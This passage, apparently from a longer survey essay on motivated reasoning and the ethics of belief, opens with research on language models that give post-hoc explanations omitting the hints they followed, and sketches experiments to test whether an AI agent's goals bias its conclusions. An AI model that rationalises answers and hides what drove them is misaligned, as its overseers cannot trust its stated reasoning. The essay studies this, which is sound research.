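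These results fit the idea that a model sometimes picks an answer first and argues for it afterwards. But a probe could also do well by detecting that the model finds a question hard, since a model that doesn't know the answer has more reason to take a hint. Following an expert's advice when unsure is sensible, just as it may be sensible for voters to use a party's endorsement as information. The fault is in leaving the advice out of the explanation. Nothing in the experiment gave the models a reason to want the hinted answer to be correct.

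### How to test for a wish

If an agent has wishes that bias its beliefs, a conclusion should seem likelier to it when it would benefit from that conclusion being true. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a general tilt towards good outcomes. They asked 16 models for the chance that someone's plan would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail, and concluded that 14 of the models were optimistic. Their score amounts to

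score = chance of success + chance of failure − 100

which stays the same if the two answers change places. A model that puts success at 60% and failure at 50% scores +10, but so does one that puts success at 50% and failure at 60%. If a plan really has an even chance, a hopeful model that answers 80% and 20% scores zero. A positive score therefore shows that a model's two estimates add up to too much, which is an inconsistency but not optimism. The plans also belonged to imaginary people, so the models had nothing to gain from their success.

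A better test would copy the experiments on people that randomly assigned what participants wanted. An agent could analyse data about an invented chemical, so that it had no prior beliefs about it. In half the runs it could achieve its goal only if the chemical were safe, and in the other half only if it were harmful. If the goal biases its reasoning, the agent should search longer after unwelcome results and choose analyses that suit its goal, and both tendencies should reverse when its goal does. Otherwise, it should reach the same conclusions in both halves.

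The agent's benefit would have to depend on the truth about the chemical and not on what it reported. Otherwise it could give an answer it didn't believe to collect a reward. Engelmann and colleagues took the same precaution with people, whose answers had no effect on whether they received a shock. The agent should also gain from being accurate. The researchers should not tell it which answer to favour, because they would then be testing its obedience.

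The hardest part is making sure the agent cares about the goal. Telling it that it will benefit may have no more effect than telling Pate's models to justify a party affiliation they didn't have. Howe and Carroll's method suggests training an agent to pursue something first and only then showing it evidence about whether it can succeed.

Michael Thaler's test measures how much people trust messages that give them no reason for trust or distrust. If an AI agent taking this test trusted welcome messages more, and its trust shifted the other way when researchers reversed its goal, its prior beliefs could not explain the difference, even on familiar subjects. Probes could then show when the bias begins. If they could predict the agent's conclusion as soon as it learned what it stood to gain, before it had seen any data, the conclusion could not have come from the evidence.

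## Is it ever rational to let values decide what to believe or think about?

Psychologists usually treat a wish's influence on a conclusion as a bias. But everyone's interests also influence what they think about, and this seems unavoidable. A cardiologist reads about hearts rather than beetles because she cares about her patients. Concluding that a patient's heart is healthy because she likes him would be very different. Values might therefore properly influence which propositions a person considers, even if they should not influence which ones she accepts.

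### Leaving most questions unasked

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out that any belief has endless logical consequences. For example, "it is raining" implies "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" and "it is raining or the moon is made of butter." A person who tried to believe everything that followed from her beliefs would never do anything else. Harman concluded that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities, a principle known as clutter avoidance, and should add a new belief only if they are interested in whether it is true.

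Jane Friedman has drawn a more radical conclusion, which *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022) describes and rejects. Friedman calls a question junk for a person if answering it would serve none of that person's interests. On her principle, people must not believe either answer to a question that is junk for them, however good their evidence. Evidence alone would then never be enough to make a belief permissible.

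Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reply with an example. A man believes, on good evidence, that it will rain today and that his neighbour takes an umbrella to work when it rains. He happens to wonder whether the neighbour will take an umbrella today. He doesn't care about the answer, but it is obvious, and it would be strange to criticise him for reaching it. They suggest that his only mistake, if he made one, was spending time on the question. Similarly, someone who has to read a book of bird trivia to find a hidden message does nothing wrong by picking up some facts about birds. She would be wasting her time only if she stopped to wonder which species of goose lays the most eggs.

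On this view, a person's interests should guide which questions she asks, and the evidence should settle the answers. This is sensible, but the two are hard to keep separate, because a person who chooses her questions carefully enough can also affect the answers she reaches.

### Checking only the unwelcome evidence

Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), shows how this can happen without any obvious mistake. Kelly imagines Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*, hearing Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. Cebes might reason that souls are not immortal, so the argument must be wrong somewhere. That would be dogmatic, since he could dismiss any opposing argument this way. Or his disbelief might lead him to examine the argument with unusual care and discover that Socrates has used a word in two senses. That flaw is real even though he was looking for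 it. Kelly thinks the same is true when a wish prompts the search. Robert Nozick openly set out to find mistakes in arguments against free will because he wanted to conclude that people have it. Any mistake he found would have been just as serious if an opponent of free will had been disappointed to find it.

Kelly's argument has roughly these steps:

1. How long to spend examining a piece of evidence is a practical question. The answer can depend on whether one has a plane to catch, whereas how confident to be depends on the evidence.
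2. It can be reasonable to spend longer on evidence that conflicts with one's beliefs. Scientists put far more work into explaining anomalies than into finding new explanations for results their theories already cover.
3. Longer examination uncovers more real flaws and more good alternative explanations.
4. A person who knows of a flaw or a good alternative should give the evidence less weight.
5. A person who knows of none has no such reason, even if she would have found one by looking.
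6. So someone who looks hard only at contrary evidence may be reasonable in becoming more confident of what she already believed, as long as she doesn't realise how her habit has affected what she knows.

Suppose a woman hopes the death penalty deters murder, but thinks the odds are even. She has five studies that find deterrence and five that find none. Each sound study doubles the odds in favour of its conclusion, but two of the studies on each side have a flaw that makes them worthless. She checks only the unwelcome studies, discards two of them, and is left with five against three. Taking those at face value, she ends up 80% confident in deterrence, or odds of 4 to 1. A man with the opposite hope who checked only the studies he disliked would end up at 20%. Anyone who checked all ten would have three on each side and stay at 50%.

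Emily McWilliams objects to the fifth step. According to Westfall's *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, McWilliams counts a flaw as part of a person's evidence if the person could have found it by thinking further and failed to only because they weren't motivated to. The woman's evidence would then include the flaws in the welcome studies, so she would not be entitled to her 80%. Westfall replies that a sufficiently motivated person might find almost any flaw, so on this view nobody who missed a subtle one could have a justified belief. Westfall accepts that some minimum of scrutiny is required, but admits to not knowing where to set it.

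McWilliams also uses the problem against evidentialism, the theory that whether a belief is justified depends only on the evidence the person has. *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism* argues that the theory counts beliefs as justified even when people gather and process evidence in self-serving ways, although most of us would intuitively call those beliefs unjustified. This is some reason to think evidentialism is incomplete. In *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning*, Yim objects that Kelly fails to distinguish a person's response to the evidence she has now from her earlier responses, which determined what evidence she would end up with. The woman's confidence may fit the eight studies she has left, but that doesn't excuse how she reduced the original ten to eight.

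Another objection is that the order in which people receive evidence should not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe, and Kelly agrees that it should not. Yet someone persuaded by an early study will examine the next one more critically, so the order does seem to matter. Kelly answers that people who have examined the same studies differently no longer have the same evidence, since each knows of flaws and explanations that the other has missed. Westfall thinks this makes it impossible to think harder about the same evidence, because thinking would always change it. Westfall prefers to say that the rule about order applies to ideal reasoners, and that people with limited time do better by sometimes breaking it.

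Westfall defends unequal scrutiny on the grounds that surprising evidence is more likely to be misleading, as when a friend known to be kind seems to do something cruel. This seems right, but it justifies scrutiny guided by a well-founded expectation, not by a wish. The woman with ten studies checked the unwelcome ones because she disliked their findings. She had no opinion about deterrence, so she had no reason to expect more flaws on one side.

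Kelly thinks the woman is excused only while she doesn't know that her checking was selective. Suppose a man hears about Leopold only from a friend who tells him everything bad and nothing good. He can reasonably think badly of Leopold until he learns what his friend has been doing, but then he has to adjust. Two of the five studies the woman checked were flawed, so she can adjust too, by assuming that each unchecked study has a 40% chance of being flawed. If flawed studies are equally likely to reach either conclusion, each unchecked study should multiply her odds by only 1.5. She would then finish at about 49%, almost where she would have been if she had checked them all.

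In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip extends the duty to adjust to anyone whose beliefs are suspiciously convenient for them. One example is Connor, a billionaire who sincerely believes, for quite sophisticated reasons, that income tax is theft. The belief's convenience is some evidence that Connor has engaged in motivated reasoning and overrated his arguments, so he should be less confident. The evidence is stronger when there is a pattern, as with a judge who claims to follow only the plain meaning of the law and keeps finding that it agrees with her politics.

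Some philosophers reply that Connor should keep his belief if the arguments really support it and drop it if they don't. Worsnip thinks this is advice for ideal reasoners. It is of little use to Connor, because bad arguments for low taxes seem to him just like good ones. But we can't tell who is right about income tax from whose belief is convenient. A person who would benefit from higher taxes on billionaires may have an equally convenient belief, and if so, both should be less sure.

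### Clifford's shipowner and James's reply

Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), describes a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He suspects that it needs expensive repairs, and his doubts make him unhappy, so he reminds himself that it has survived many voyages and comes to believe sincerely that it is safe. The ship sinks and the passengers drown. Clifford holds him responsible for their deaths, and adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief. Clifford concludes that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

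Part of Clifford's argument, as the University of Colorado's *Philosophy 1600* presents it, is that unsupported beliefs can harm other people. An obvious objection is that the shipowner's action was wrong, not his belief, since he could have ordered an inspection whatever he believed. Clifford replied that a man who has already made up his mind can't investigate fairly. Kelly's argument supports this, because even a shipowner who inspected the ship might scrutinize only the reports of damage. Clifford's claim that *every* unsupported belief is wrong is harder to accept. He thought that even trivial ones encourage a habit of credulity that spreads to other people, but a dying woman's private hope of recovery seems unlikely to make anyone much more credulous.

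William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896), arguing that people aim both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims can conflict. Someone who never believed anything would make no errors but would miss every truth. Clifford cared much more about avoiding errors, and James thought this preference was a matter of temperament and could not be supported by evidence.

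James thought feelings could settle what to believe only when the evidence could not, and only when the choice was a "genuine option". An option is genuine if both answers seem possible to the person, the matter is important, and putting off the decision amounts to making it. His main example was religious belief, where he thought a person who waits for proof loses the same benefits as one who disbelieves. He also discussed beliefs that help make themselves true. For example, a man who assumes that a new acquaintance likes him will be friendlier, and so more likely to be liked, than one who demands proof first.

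The shipowner can't use this defence, because an inspection would have provided the evidence he lacked. The coffee drinker who rejects an article about caffeine can't use it either when further research could settle the question. James's conditions therefore exclude most of the motivated reasoning that psychologists study. Even when the conditions are met, they may justify less than James wanted. The man with the new acquaintance has to decide whether to be friendly, but he can be friendly without being certain that the acquaintance likes him.

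### When one mistake is worse than the other

It is easier to justify letting values affect how much evidence is enough. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. To accept a hypothesis, meaning to treat it as settled and act on it, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be surer that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

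Suppose a regulator has to call a drug safe or unsafe. Let *p* be the probability that it is safe, *H* the harm done by calling an unsafe drug safe, and *D* the harm done by calling a safe drug unsafe. The expected harm of calling it safe is (1 − *p*) × *H*, and the expected harm of calling it unsafe is *p* × *D*. The regulator should therefore call it safe only if

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *D*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If calling an unsafe drug safe is 19 times worse than the other mistake, the threshold is 95%. Suppose the regulator starts at even odds that the drug is safe, and that a safe drug is three times as likely as an unsafe one to pass each trial.

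| Trials passed | Probability that the drug is safe | Accept if the mistakes are equally bad? | Accept if a false "safe" is 19 times worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 90% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 96% | Yes | Yes |

Values change the last column but not the probabilities. After two trials, a cautious regulator and a relaxed one should both think there is a 90% chance that the drug is safe, although only the relaxed one should approve it. A regulator who lowered that figure to 60% because a mistake would be terrible would be reasoning badly, and would also be counting the danger twice, because the threshold for approval already reflects it.

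The formula also excludes wishes. A manufacturer may badly want the drug to be safe, but *H* and *D* measure only the consequences of mistakes. Thagard and Kunda's program raised its standard of evidence when a conclusion was unwelcome to Sandra, who drinks coffee. Inductive risk would often require the opposite. Wrongly deciding that coffee is harmful would deprive her of a pleasure, while wrongly deciding that it is safe could make her seriously ill, so she should demand more evidence for the conclusion she would like.

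In 1956 Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let the regulator choose the threshold for acting on it. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the claim that the probability has that value. Heather Douglas strengthened the reply in 2000 by pointing to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. For example, pathologists who looked at the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Whoever classified the doubtful slides had to risk either overstating or understating the number of tumours.

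Douglas's examples suggest that it is difficult to keep values out of the probabilities altogether. If a pathologist calls every doubtful slide a tumour to protect the public, her caution will affect any probability that others calculate from her count. She can limit this effect by reporting how many slides were doubtful. Douglas allows a scientist to use values in choosing what to study and in deciding whether her evidence is sufficient, but never as evidence for or against a hypothesis.

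A few philosophers think practical interests affect knowledge as well as acceptance. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, argues that a person often stops knowing something when she is about to rely on it and could easily check it first. On such a view, a cook who remembers that a sauce contains no nuts may not know it while she is serving a guest with an allergy and the jar is within reach. This gives her a reason to check the label, but no reason to believe what she hopes to find there.

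### Can motivated belief be worth having?

Ignorance is easier to defend than false belief. Not learning something is often rational because finding out would take too much time or money. Daniel Williams distinguishes this "rational ignorance" from motivated ignorance, in which a person avoids knowledge because of the consequences of having it. A man may avoid learning how farmers treat pigs, although he could find out in ten minutes, because he would then feel guilty or have to stop eating bacon. Williams argues that motivated ignorance can also be rational in the practical sense, especially in politics, where a voter has little to gain from knowing an awkward fact.

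The argument shows at most that ignorance can be good for the person who chooses it. Until his ship sank, Clifford's shipowner also benefited from not knowing what state it was in. When many voters find it convenient to ignore the same fact, they can elect a government that none of them would have chosen if they had known that fact.

In "Rationalization Is Rational" (2020), Fiery Cushman makes the bolder claim that people may learn something useful by inventing beliefs and desires that would have made their past actions sensible, even though they get their real motives wrong. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social custom rather than reasoning. Suppose a woman always leaves a certain path before dusk because her parents did, but tells herself that she leaves because the path is dangerous after dark. She is wrong about her own motive, but the danger may well be why the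 custom arose. She can now use the idea in planning, for example by avoiding similar paths elsewhere.

What she learns this way can be no more reliable than whatever produced the action. Customs and instincts may reflect long experience, but in Festinger and Carlsmith's study an experimenter asked students to tell someone that a boring task was exciting. If the students concluded from having said so that the task must have been fairly interesting, they learned nothing true about it. When Dana keeps the extra change and then decides that the newspaper seller is a fool, she is following self-interest, which is no guide to whether the money is hers. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that rationalisation has some benefits but conclude that people, including philosophers, would reason better about moral and philosophical questions if they did less of it.

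The best-known psychological defence of flattering beliefs is a 1988 review by Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown. They argued that mentally healthy people tend to see themselves too positively, exaggerate their control over events and expect too much of the future, and that these "positive illusions" help them to be happy, care about others and work productively. Their claim was empirical, unlike the economists' models of useful false beliefs.

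Critics objected that many of the studies did not measure whether people's views of themselves were accurate. A woman who rates herself as kinder than average may be right. In 1995 Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder compared people's descriptions of themselves with the judgements of people who had observed them. Those who thought better of themselves than the observers did tended to have poorer social skills and more psychological problems. Richard Robins and Jennifer Beer found in 2001 that students who overestimated their academic ability felt better in the short term, but lost self-esteem and interest in their studies as college went on. A large meta-analysis in 2019 gave Taylor and Brown more support, finding that people with inflated views of themselves do tend to report greater well-being, although the evidence on how others see them was more mixed. Most of this research is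 correlational, so happiness may produce some of the flattering beliefs.

Even if positive illusions make people happier, that would not make the illusions reasonable in Clifford's sense. Someone offered a million dollars to believe that the number of stars is even would have an excellent reason to want to believe it, but no evidence that it is true.

### Blame for a bias nobody can see in themselves

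Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* raises a puzzle about blaming people for their beliefs: they do not directly control what they believe, and we don't usually blame people for what they can't control. Clifford's example suggests that we can blame the shipowner for how he handled his doubts, because he could have sent for a carpenter even though he could not simply decide what to believe.

This answer is less satisfactory when the person has no doubts to suppress. Emily Pronin's research, which Yim discusses, suggests that introspection often fails to reveal a bias because the bias operates automatically and unconsciously. A woman who checks only studies with unwelcome conclusions may sincerely report that she tried to be fair. Kelly finds such cases hard to judge. The woman doesn't know that her evidence is skewed, just as the man didn't know about his friend's reports on Leopold, but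 she skewed it herself.

She can still learn about the bias from outside, as people learn they have high blood pressure without feeling it. Anyone who knows that people tend to be easier on welcome evidence has a reason to take precautions, such as asking what she would have thought of a study if it had found the opposite. Asking this question removed the bias in Charles Lord's 1984 experiment. It seems unfair to blame someone who has never heard of this tendency, but fair to blame her if she knows about it, has time to take precautions, and doesn't bother when making a decision that could hurt someone.

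The bias isn't always hidden from the person who has it. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that when people favour a belief for moral reasons, they often know it and think they are right to reason that way. For example, someone might think that she ought to believe the best of a friend whatever the evidence. Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, likewise found that many people approve of motivated reasoning, and that only those who approved of it showed a self-serving bias. People who knowingly reason this way can't claim to be unaware of it, though they may sincerely disagree with Clifford about how closely beliefs ought to follow the evidence.

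We can also criticise a belief without blaming the believer. Hazlett (2024), in *From Doxastic Blame to Doxastic Shame*, argues that people can fittingly feel ashamed of a belief even if they are not responsible for it, because shame requires only that they have fallen short of what others could legitimately expect. Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence*, argues that people have a duty to update on available evidence unless something else they know undermines it. She describes failing to do so as a kind of malfunction, which can occur without anyone choosing it, as when a heart pumps badly.

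Yim points out that a person usually accuses her opponent of motivated reasoning, and not herself, because she can't detect any bias in her own thinking. But if people often can't detect their biases by introspection, her failure to find one is poor evidence that she has none. Yim concludes that to justify the accusation, the accuser would need a way to establish the facts, or her own impartiality, without relying on other people, and doubts that anyone has one. This goes too far, because an experiment can reveal a bias even when the researcher doesn't know the right answer, as Kunda's trivia experiment did. But its results are averages, so they can't show which participants were biased.
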